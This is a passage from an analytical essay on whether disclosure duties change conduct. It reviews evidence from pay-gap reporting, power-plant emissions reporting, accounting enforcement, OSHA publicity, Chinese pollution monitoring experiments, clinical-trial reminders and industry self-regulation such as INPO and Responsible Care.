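The British government wanted the publication of gender pay gaps to prompt employers to act, according to the Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023). Job applicants, at least, have a reason to look at the figures. Blundell's earlier research, summarised in LSE's *Gender pay gap closes by one fifth after reporting introduced* (2021), found that women looking for work would accept a 4.9 percent pay cut to avoid an employer with a large gap, while men's willingness to take a job didn't depend on the gap.

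Blundell and colleagues tested whether the audience mattered by comparing employers under more and less public scrutiny. Those under more scrutiny seem to have reduced their pay gaps the most. They call this evidence suggestive, and, as with She's findings on California's supply-chain law, the employers under more scrutiny may differ in other ways too. The gap also narrowed through slower raises for men, which is a little odd if the pressure came from female applicants, because an employer that was losing them would do better to offer women more. Slower raises for men look more like a manager's attempt to improve a published ratio.

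A rough comparison with Denmark doesn't suggest that publication works better either. The pay gap narrowed by about 1.6 points in Britain, where firms' figures were public, and by about 2 points in Denmark, where they were internal. But the Danish firms were much smaller, and the two countries started with different gaps.

Another British study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021), reports that the gap shrank between the first and second years of reporting only in firms with 250 to 499 employees. Comparisons based on a size threshold are most informative about firms just above it, so the 19 percent may not apply to Britain's largest companies, which are the ones newspapers write about.

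The blog also explains that the published figure doesn't measure unequal pay for the same work. A gap can arise because men hold more of the senior posts. An airline that pays men and women equally as pilots and equally as cabin crew will still report a large gap if most of its pilots are men. Its managers learn little from the calculation because they can already see that most of their pilots are men. Austria's breakdown by occupation gives managers more information, but it had no effect on pay.

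### Power plants and the 25,000-ton threshold

Pay figures concern a company's own employees, but a power plant's carbon dioxide harms nobody in particular at the plant, so emissions reporting provides a different test of whether disclosure changes the discloser's behaviour. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, launched in 2010, required any facility that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report the amount to the EPA, which published it online. A plant that failed to report broke the Clean Air Act and risked a penalty, but the programme neither limited emissions nor charged for them.

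Emissions might fall because managers learned something from the figures or because they worried about who else would see them. A simple comparison of reporting and non-reporting plants can't show which.

Sorabh Tomar, an accounting researcher, argues that managers cut their plants' emissions after learning how they compare with those of their peers. A manager who knows only that her plant emitted 90,000 tons can't tell whether that is good. If she sees that a similar plant emitted 70,000, she knows that improvement is possible. Unlike learning from one's own measurements, this requires somebody to publish the figures. It doesn't require an outside audience, so a database open only to the industry should work just as well. But this kind of learning is hard to separate from outside pressure, because investors and campaigners can make the same comparison, and both managers and outsiders can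 do so most easily when a plant has many similar peers.

In an article for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a researcher describes a study of power plants he did with Lavender Yang and Pierre Jinghong Liang. After 2010, carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity, measured in tons, fell by 7 percent at reporting plants relative to plants below the reporting threshold. The fall was 10 percent at plants whose owners had publicly traded shares, and 14 percent at plants whose owners belonged to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. He suggests shareholder pressure as one reason.

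Two other details support this reading. First, the Department of Energy had been collecting data on these plants for years, in a much less visible format. The plants' owners could therefore already work out their emission rates, and the new programme mostly made this information easier for others to find. Second, companies that owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their smaller plants, which didn't have to, rose by between 25 and 60 percent. If managers had merely discovered a cheap way to save fuel, they would have used it at all their plants.

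This evidence isn't conclusive. Large listed companies have more money for new equipment, and cheap shale gas was leading American generators to switch from coal in the same years, which could have affected large plants more than small ones.

The percentages alone don't show how much of the cut the shift undid, because plants that don't report are small by definition, and a large percentage increase at a small plant may add few tons. If each plant's output stays the same and the small plant stays under 25,000 tons, a plant whose emissions rise by 25 percent started at no more than 20,000 tons and adds at most 5,000. With a 60 percent rise, it started at no more than 15,625 tons and adds at most 9,375. The next table compares those increases with a 7 percent cut at one reporting plant, for three hypothetical plant sizes.

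| Reporting plant emits | 7 percent cut | Share undone by one small plant, at +25 percent | Share undone, at +60 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 tons | 3,500 tons | 143 percent | 268 percent |
| 100,000 tons | 7,000 tons | 71 percent | 134 percent |
| 1,000,000 tons | 70,000 tons | 7 percent | 13 percent |

A single small plant could more than cancel the cut at a reporting plant not far above the threshold. To cancel a 70,000-ton cut at a million-ton plant, a company would need at least eight small plants, or fourteen if their emissions rose by only 25 percent. The company could also move output to the small plants, which would raise their emissions by more than the increase in their emission rates implies. Even then, it would need at least three plants that had previously emitted almost nothing, because a plant can't add more than 25,000 tons without having to report. Since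 the largest plants produce most of the industry's carbon dioxide, the shift probably undid only a small part of the total cut, if the cut was real.

That condition matters because the shift may have inflated the 7 percent. The comparison group consisted of plants below the threshold, including the plants whose rates had risen. If those plants made up a fifth of the group and their rates rose by 35 percent, the group's average would have risen by 7 percent. The reporting plants would then seem to have improved by nearly 7 percent even if their own rates had not changed.

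Williams (2025), in *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, takes a more positive, though cautious, view of the evidence as a whole. She reads American and British research as showing that mandatory reporting reduces emissions. In the theory she discusses, investors can use better data to price a company's climate risk, which makes capital more expensive for laggards. Under that theory, a report that investors never see would be unlikely to reduce emissions.

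### The nudge on the discloser

In *The Enforcement Value of Disclosure*, Bornstein (2023) writes about "equality disclosures", such as reports on harassment complaints, board diversity and employees' pay. Governments usually judge a disclosure rule by what it does for the people who receive the information. Bornstein argues that they should also count the benefit when having to disclose nudges an organisation towards monitoring itself and obeying the law.

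A Danish survey provides some direct evidence of self-monitoring. Three years after the pay law passed, companies said it had made them more attentive to pay and pay gaps. This evidence is self-reported, but no outsider was reading the companies' figures, so it is more relevant to a disclosure duty without readers than anything from Britain. Such attention may change little, however. Austrian employers compiled more detailed figures and discussed them with their staff, but continued to pay men and women as before.

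The power plant evidence supports the argument less than it seems to. Disclosure apparently changed what the owners did, but they already knew the figures, and they responded most where shareholders could see the figures too. Bornstein's nudge also covers this kind of response, because a company may start monitoring itself when it expects outsiders to look. A legislator deciding whether an unread report would work has to separate that response from self-monitoring that happens without an outside audience. The Danish pay law is the only one of these cases in which the second kind may have changed conduct.

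Bornstein's other effect, obeying the law, could have only a small influence in these cases. It was already illegal to pay a woman less than a man for the same work, but an average gap doesn't show whether an employer has done so, and the power plants' emissions broke no limit in the reporting programme. Managers who compile a pay gap or an emissions total still have to decide whether it is a problem, while those who list violations at a mine or a water supplier know what the law requires them to fix.

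## Experiments that change enforcement or monitoring

The pay and emissions laws differed in who could see a report. In other natural experiments, organisations reported to much the same readers as before, but an authority started checking the reports more closely. Researchers have also run randomised experiments in which campaigners or volunteers monitored some organisations and not others. Random assignment means the researchers don't have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

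Such studies can help a legislator with a small budget judge whether an attentive audience can replace a penalty, or whether neither works without the other.

### New accounting rules with and without new enforcement

In 2005 the European Union began requiring most listed companies to follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Many other countries adopted them around the same time. Researchers then reported several benefits for investors, including that shares became easier and cheaper to trade.

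The cost of trading depends partly on trust in a company's accounts. A dealer might buy a share for £9.90 and sell it for £10.10. The 20p difference, 2 percent of the midpoint price, is the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen it when they fear that a trader knows more than they do, so more trustworthy accounts should narrow it. Economists call a market liquid when spreads are narrow and trading is easy.

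Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, suspected that researchers were crediting the standards with the effects of changes in enforcement. The EU had told governments to enforce the standards but hadn't specified how. They surveyed regulators and accountants and identified five European countries that had substantially tightened enforcement just as the standards took effect: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. (Norway is outside the EU but follows its financial market rules.) Most other countries had not, and a few did so in a different year.

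The study's data covered 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. It used the fact that companies with different financial years switched to the standards at different times. A company whose year ended in December 2005 switched before one whose year ended in June 2006. If only the first company's shares became more liquid in early 2006, a general boom is an unlikely cause, because it would have affected both.

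| Countries | Adopted the standards | Tightened enforcement | Liquidity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five European countries | Yes | At the same time | Up 18 to 23 percent |
| Other EU countries | Yes | Not at the same time | No clear change on adoption |
| Adopters outside the EU | Yes | Not at the same time | No clear change on adoption |
| Adopters that tightened enforcement in another year, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | Yes | Mostly later | Up about 16 percent after enforcement changed |
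| Japan | No | 2005 | Up about 15 percent |

Some companies had adopted the standards voluntarily before 2005, so the mandate hardly changed their accounting. Their shares also became more liquid, but only in the five countries with new enforcement. Christensen and colleagues found no reliable difference between these companies' gains and those of companies switching for the first time. If the standards themselves had been responsible, the first-time switchers should have gained more.

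The gains in the five countries don't seem to be due only to good regulators who would have made any new rule work. Australia's regulators have a similar record to Britain's, but the standards brought no significant gain in liquidity there. In one version of the calculation, however, liquidity also rose somewhat in well-regulated EU countries without a major change in enforcement. Christensen and colleagues suggest that some of them, such as Denmark, had tightened enforcement more gradually.

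They don't claim that enforcement explains everything. Governments chose when to tighten it, and some made other changes at the same time, as Germany did when it tightened its auditing rules in 2005. In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, a published discussion of the study, Barth and Israeli (2013) argue that its evidence, taken at face value, suggests that both enforcement and the standards mattered. The main evidence that enforcement could work without the standards comes from a single country, Japan.

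In the first years, enforcement mostly meant that somebody read the accounts, not that companies faced heavy fines. Germany set up a private panel with no official powers, which could refer uncooperative companies to the financial regulator. It examined about 130 companies a year, roughly 15 percent of those listed, and found errors in about a third of those it examined. The errors became public, and share prices reacted. In Britain, reviews usually ended with the company agreeing to correct its future accounts. Norway imposed fines, but only from 2008.

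Investors already read company accounts, so these markets had one of the most attentive audiences a disclosure rule could have. The markets still benefited when officials who read the filings could demand answers. Those officials relied on investors for much of the work of punishing companies. However, the outcome measures how much traders trusted the filings, not whether companies ran their businesses differently.

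A second study, *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016), examines two EU directives, one against insider trading and market manipulation and the other on companies' regular reporting. It uses the fact that countries adopted the directives at different times, for reasons such as the pace of their legislatures. Suppose one country adopts a directive in 2005 and another in 2007. A financial shock in 2006 hits both, but only the first has the directive, so comparing them in that year helps estimate the directive's effect.

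Countries adopted the directives on different dates, so the researchers could separate the directives' effects from those of other events in Europe. But each country introduced a directive's text and its enforcement together, so to isolate the effect of enforcement, they compared countries that implemented the same text more and less strictly. Liquidity rose overall, but more where implementation was stricter and where securities regulation had traditionally been tougher. In an earlier version of the paper, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014) concluded that the weaker countries did not catch up and that harmonising the rules made countries diverge.

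The reporting directive also required each country to have an authority that examines companies' disclosures. In a check for the IFRS study, Christensen and colleagues treated the introduction of these authorities as a change in enforcement and found that liquidity improved only where regulatory quality was already high. This suggests that creating an authority by law may not produce much enforcement.

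### Press releases about safety fines

In the accounting studies, governments added enforcement where an audience already existed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had inspected and fined workplaces for decades, instead added an audience in 2009, when it began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy called for a release whenever the fine was at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

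Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment, with a method called regression discontinuity. Plants fined $39,000 and $41,000 have probably committed similar violations, but only the second qualifies for a press release. If workplaces near the second plant then improve more than workplaces near the first, the publicity is a likely cause.

Other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules after OSHA publicised a violation, and fewer of their workers were injured. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to *Study*, an account in the trade magazine JLC, nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

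The figure of 210 is a ratio, so it partly reflects how little one more inspection achieves. It also comes from cases close to the cutoff, and a release about a much smaller fine might attract no coverage. Still, a fall in injuries is stronger evidence than a count of filings, and it is hard to see why injuries would have fallen at plants near the publicised ones if the publicity had done nothing.

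Both plants in the example paid nearly the same fine, so Johnson's estimate shows what publicity adds to a penalty. He found evidence that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from their workers. Workers who learn that a nearby plant is dangerous might ask harder questions about their own, and leave or organise if they dislike the answers. An article by the American Economic Association suggests that the decline of unions and local newspapers could therefore weaken the effect.

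The publicity also depended on the penalty. OSHA publicized violations that its inspectors had found and fined companies for. A company's own annual safety statement contains no such finding, so a reporter would have little reason to write about it. Johnson's comparison includes no plants that received publicity without a fine, so it cannot show how workers would react to a bad record that no authority had punished.

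### Campaigners who rate Chinese cities

China's central government requires cities to publish information about pollution, such as which factories have broken the limits and how officials dealt with complaints. Many cities publish much less than required. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese campaign group, rates cities on how well they comply. A city that does everything the national rules require would score 60 out of 100 on its index. The other 40 points are for making the information easy to find and use.

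Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, used the index in an experiment. They picked 50 cities that the group had never rated, scored them all, and paired cities with similar scores. They then randomly chose one city in each pair, and the group published its score. Those 25 cities also received reports by post, while the other 25 did not know they were being scored.

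| Average score | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with published ratings | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Cities scored in secret | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Estimated effect of the rating | | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The first-year effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second-year estimate is less certain (p = 0.06). If the ratings had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time. Cities in both groups disclosed more over the two years, probably because the central government was also pressing them, and about half of the rated cities' improvement would have happened without the ratings.

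Anderson and colleagues chose cities that they expected to respond, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. But unrated cities improved almost as much if the group rated another city in their province, so comparing rated with unrated cities understates the ratings' effect. Rated cities may also have learned which items earned points and concentrated on those. Most importantly, the score measures only disclosure, so the experiment shows that outside monitoring can get public bodies to disclose more, but not whether air or water became cleaner.

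There is little sign that residents read the ratings and complained, which would be the obvious explanation. Anderson and colleagues counted social media posts, news stories and petitions about pollution. In the rated cities, two measures of news coverage rose, two measures of social media discussion fell, and the rest showed no clear difference. Petitions may have increased slightly. The researchers also interviewed officials in 20 of the cities. None described significant public pressure to disclose, and all said they were receiving instructions from higher levels of government.

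The campaigners therefore had a higher authority behind them. Local officials in China depend on their superiors for promotion, but checking what a city has published takes those superiors a lot of work. Scoring one city took the researchers about a week of one person's time. A local scholar told them that the upper level of government had done only one large inspection in two years, and had then publicly criticised the offices that did badly. With a published rating, the superiors can punish local officials without having to do the checking themselves.

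Anderson and colleagues set this out as a game between a city and the central government. The city gains *r* by ignoring a mandate and loses *η* if the central government catches it. Checking costs the central government *c*. Public discontent over the city's failure costs it *δ*, and by enforcing the mandate it can recover a share *e* of that loss. If the penalty is larger than the gain, and checking is worth its cost, neither side settles on one fixed choice. The city ignores the mandate with probability

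*c* / (*e* × *δ*)

and the central government checks with probability *r* / *η*.

With invented values of 20 for *c*, 100 for *δ* and one half for *e*, the city ignores the mandate 40 percent of the time. If a campaign group takes over some of the checking and *c* falls to 15, the city ignores it 30 percent of the time.

The formula for how often the city ignores the mandate doesn't include the size of the penalty, *η*. If the central government doubles *η*, it can check half as often, and the city ignores the mandate just as often as before. But the formula holds only while the penalty exceeds the gain, *r*. If *η* is smaller than *r*, the city does best to ignore the mandate every time, even if campaigners make checking free. In this model, a campaign group's rating is useful only if somebody else can punish the city.

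The central government also decides what campaigners may do. One local group that used the index told the researchers that a city had sued to stop its ratings, while the provincial environment office encouraged it to continue. Another had planned to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water, but the government cancelled the project.

### Complaints in private and in public

A second Chinese experiment used emissions as its outcome. China's environment ministry collects hourly readings from automatic monitors at 24,620 large plants, which produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Anyone can see the readings online in real time. Even so, more than a third of the plants exceeded their emissions limits in 2019. Publishing good data about violations was not enough to prevent them, even though local regulators had the data and could fine the plants.

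Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned these plants to groups for eight months. When a plant in a treated group broke a limit, volunteers complained either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to Twitter, depending on the plant's group. The private and public complaints used essentially the same wording. The volunteers did not complain about plants in the control group. They responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

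Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60 percent compared with the control group. Sulphur dioxide concentrations in the plants' emissions fell by 12.2 percent, and chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, fell by 3.7 percent. Private complaints brought only modest improvements. Most of the reduction came from plants that had often broken the limits before, and Buntaine and colleagues found no evidence that companies had tampered with the monitors.

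The posts attracted fewer than one like or share on average. The researchers also added ten likes and shares to some posts, chosen at random, and regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply to those posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Ten likes is very little attention in a country of China's size, so regulators seem to have been reacting to what a visible complaint might turn into. In the published version of the study, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution.

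Regulators could have responded to these complaints by moving inspectors from other plants, which would have shifted pollution to those plants. To test for this, the researchers assigned 95 percent of plants to treatment in some cities and 70 percent in others. If inspectors were neglecting the untreated plants, those plants should have polluted more in the cities with more treatment. They did not, and sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5 percent lower in the more heavily treated cities, though that estimate is only weakly significant.

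Private information can still help when officials are already under orders to fix the problem. China's central government requires cities to clean up "black and smelly" rivers, and the 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes research in which campaign groups shared their monitoring results with local governments. The difference from the private complaints about plants may be due to what local officials wanted. Officials who have to clean up a river can use more measurements, whereas a regulator who has been lenient with a local employer already has the data and has chosen not to use it.

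### A reminder that nobody could enforce

In both Chinese experiments, the people who complained or published ratings could rely on an official with power over the target. A trial on American reporting rules comes closer to testing a disclosure duty that has neither a penalty nor an audience. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes how Maruani and colleagues emailed people responsible for completed clinical trials to remind them of the requirement to post results. According to a registry entry that Veeva reproduces, the email looked like a survey and went to people who were breaking the rule.

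The FDA could have fined these people thousands of dollars a day but was not doing so. The emails came from researchers who had no authority over them, and no member of the public was involved. The 379 trials in the experiment were divided almost equally between a group that received the email and one that did not:

| Share with results posted | After three months | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
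| Reminder | 19% | 24% |
| No reminder | 13% | 14% |

The difference at three months could easily be due to chance, but the difference at six months, about ten more sets of results per hundred trials, probably isn't. This supports the view that disorganisation explains some missing reports. But reminders have a limited effect, since about three quarters of those who received one had still posted nothing after six months.

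The email may have worked as a reminder or as a veiled threat. It told people that the law required them to report, and some may have wondered who else had noticed that they hadn't. No group received a friendly email that didn't mention the law, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder or the threat mattered. A later German study offers some evidence that a reminder can work without a threat. Researchers emailed people who had started registering a trial but not finished. Five weeks later, 11 percent of them had completed the registration, compared with 4 percent of those who received no email.

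The FDA's mass reminders of March 2026 applied the same idea on a much larger scale, but this time the sender had the power to fine. The reminders should have worked better than Maruani's emails if recipients saw them as a first step up the enforcement pyramid, though the effect may have been about the same if recipients had noticed that the FDA never fines anyone.

### Substitutes or complements

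People who favour disclosure over regulation tend to assume that audiences and penalties are substitutes, so that a good audience makes a penalty unnecessary. The opposite view is that they are complements, and each does more when the other is present. An invented example shows what it would take to tell which is right. Suppose researchers could assign companies to four conditions and count how many of them improve:

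| | No audience | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| Penalty | 40 percent | ? |

The audience alone adds 20 percentage points, and the penalty alone adds 30. If the effects are additive, 60 percent will improve when both are present. A higher figure would mean that the two are complements, and a lower one that they are at least partly substitutes. At 40 percent, the audience would add nothing where the penalty already applied.

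Nobody has run this experiment. Each of the studies above started with something already in place and added to it:

| Study | Already in place | Added | Who could punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting standards | Investors who read accounts | Official checks | Regulators, and investors once errors were public |
| Safety press releases | Inspections and fines | Publicity | OSHA, and probably workers |
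| City ratings | National rules, few inspections | A public rating | Higher levels of government |
| Complaints about plants | Public data, legal limits, regulators | Private or public complaints | Local regulators |
| Trial reminders | A legal duty with unused fines | An email | The FDA, which had fined nobody |

Johnson's study, for example, covers only the bottom row of the invented table, employers who already faced fines. He found that publicity improved their compliance, so the missing figure must be above 40. The accounting studies found that checks helped even where investors were paying attention. These results are enough to reject the strongest claim for substitution, that either an audience or a penalty makes the other redundant. They don't prove that the two are complements, because a missing figure of 50, 60 or 80 would fit them equally well.

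The evidence on how the effects came about is more helpful. Visible complaints about Chinese plants led to more inspections, and they probably would not have reduced pollution so much if inspectors had lacked the power to fine. City officials with no superiors to please would have had little reason to care about a campaign group's index. In both cases the audience worked largely by getting an authority to use powers it already had, which is a good reason to call audiences and enforcement complements. Europe's trial-reporting tracker seems to have worked similarly. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes how an advocacy campaign around the tracker eventually led policymakers to demand change from research institutions, which then improved rapidly.

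Johnson's findings support this less clearly, because an audience that can punish companies itself may not need much help from the state. If employers feared their workers, then the workers were the ones punishing them, and they might have reacted to credible news of danger even without a fine. Findings by She on California's supply-chain law also suggest that persistent campaigners can change what companies do even when the law behind the disclosure is very weak.

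Separating detection from punishment resolves part of the disagreement. Outsiders can do much of an authority's detection work. Campaigners scored cities that the Chinese government rarely inspected, and OSHA could have replaced many inspections with press releases. In that sense audiences and enforcement are substitutes, and a poorly funded regulator should welcome the help. But most of these outsiders could not punish offenders themselves and needed a regulator, a superior or an investor to act on what they found.

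The Chinese results are hard to apply to a disclosure law that gives nobody the power to punish, because a regulator could fine the plants in the experiment. This was true even of the plants that volunteers complained about privately, which is the closest the experiment came to testing a polite request from an outsider.

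## Fieldwork on industries that hold themselves to rules

Companies in the same industry can also monitor each other. They understand the technology better than campaigners do, they meet regularly, and they have a reason to watch each other, because one company's scandal can lead to new laws for all of them. If companies can discipline the laggards among them, a disclosure duty might change conduct even though no outsider reads the reports. Researchers have studied this mostly through interviews and case histories, which are better at explaining how pressure works than at measuring its effect. For the chemical industry, economists have also tested the idea across thousands of plants.

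### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American electric utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. INPO polices safety at their nuclear plants alongside the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

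Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), credits self-regulation with much of the improvement in safety after the Three Mile Island accident. The utilities were hostages in the sense that another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each had reason to worry about how the others ran theirs.

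INPO is usually described as grading plants in confidence and revealing the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives. A chief executive with a bad grade has to face the people whose businesses he is endangering. Insurers reportedly take the grades into account too. The public sees none of this, so INPO looks like a case of disclosure that works without outside readers.

The INPO case does involve coercion, though. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Even two referrals were enough that no utility could treat a later warning from INPO as mere advice. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with an industry body doing the persuading and a government agency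 able to impose sanctions.

The NRC and INPO remain close. The NRC's chair appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and the two organizations jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

The threat of sanctions can't be the whole explanation either, because the NRC was already regulating Three Mile Island when the accident happened. INPO may have added better information. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, industry representatives said data for the regulator needed stricter validation than the data they already gave INPO. Plants may therefore find it easier to tell INPO about a problem early, while the figures are still rough.

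Nobody can say how much safer INPO made the plants. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and government regulation also changed after the accident. The case is good evidence that peers can make a regulator more effective, but not that they could replace one.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

The American chemical industry had a similar reason to regulate itself. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and in polls most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

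Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

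Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes, though it had begun to offer help to members making slow progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

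Responsible Care was a private programme rather than a law, but its annual self-assessments come close to a disclosure duty with no penalty and no public audience. Only the association and, to some extent, other members read them.

King and Lenox set out three ways it might still have worked. Executives could embarrass laggards at the association's thousands of meetings a year. Managers might absorb the values in the codes and start to care more about pollution. And companies could learn cheaper or better methods from each other. The opposing theory was that membership would be a "smoke screen", making clean and dirty companies look alike. Dirty companies would join for protection and then feel less pressure to improve.

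To test these theories, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory to compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Simply adding up each plant's emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox weighted each one by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report if it spills. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

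relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted for a plant of that size and type

(The study also standardised the result.) A plant that emits 1,300 weighted pounds when plants of its size and type typically emit 1,000 is dirtier than expected. If its emissions fall to 1,100 the next year while the prediction falls to 800, it has cut 200 pounds but hasn't improved relative to its peers.

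Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted heavily for their type, were large or well known, or operated in a more polluting branch of the industry. In the simpler statistical model, members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than non-members'.

That last difference lost its statistical significance in a model that gave every company or plant its own baseline. This model removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, but its estimate of the programme's effect comes only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed companies down, though they are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

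The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit, because some of that benefit would appear in the comparison group.

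### Did membership make pollution worse?

Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from the rest in ways that no data set records. Companies that find pollution hard to cut might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Companies already planning to clean up might join for the publicity, which would make it look better than it is.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get round this by using the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution happens at individual plants. Their earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme,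 for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should give a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

Economists call the New Jersey pressure an instrumental variable. It is valid only if it affects pollution in Louisiana through membership and in no other way. If Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this kind of error, but such tests can't rule it out entirely.

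Their final study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by members had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the gap equalled nearly four years' progress. The exact figure deserves some scepticism, because the earlier version, with fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase in air pollution of 7 to 9 percent relative to plant size in several others. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

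They also criticised the data King and Lenox had used to estimate plants' size in earlier years, which came from a question about how production had changed since the year before. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might answer 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like these tend to hide real effects, including beneficial ones.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined whether the programme prevented accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Later research on the chemical industry cites their findings as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. Both results could be right. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, so a company has its own reasons to copy a neighbour's safety practices, whereas it can release a little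 more solvent than its neighbour for years without anybody noticing.

### Why the nuclear case went differently

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who belonged | Every utility with a nuclear plant | About a tenth of companies, including many of the largest |
| Who checked members | INPO | Each member checked itself |
| What could happen to a laggard | A report to the NRC and a shutdown | An offer of help |
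| Evidence on conduct | Case history without non-members | Comparisons with non-members, mostly unfavourable |

King and Lenox also point out that the nuclear case involved far fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility loses little by teaching something to a neighbour it doesn't compete with, but a chemical company that does the same may be helping a rival.

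The chemical companies in Responsible Care were also protecting something different, their industry's reputation. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch all suffer directly if the fish run out, but pollution hurt the chemical companies only to the extent that it damaged that reputation. Their association could therefore help them by changing what people thought of the industry, even if they polluted as much as before. The nuclear industry cared about its reputation too, but it could hardly have persuaded the public to overlook a second Three Mile Island.

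In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists what the more successful programmes have in common: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks on members, and forums where members can discuss and change the rules. Responsible Care already had plenty of forums, so forums alone are evidently not enough. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme added impartial checks in 2005, when it began requiring independent certification of all participants. The unfavourable findings on pollution apply to the programme before this requirement.

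Other voluntary programmes have done better or worse than Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe substantial disagreement among researchers, some of whom find such programmes quite effective at cutting pollution. Responsible Care is therefore better evidence about self-assessment without sanctions than about self-regulation in general.

### The background threat of law

The chemical companies did face the prospect of new legislation, and avoiding it was one of their motives. That threat failed to make them cut pollution, partly because each company can leave the work to the others when the whole industry is threatened. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry rather than on the companies responsible.

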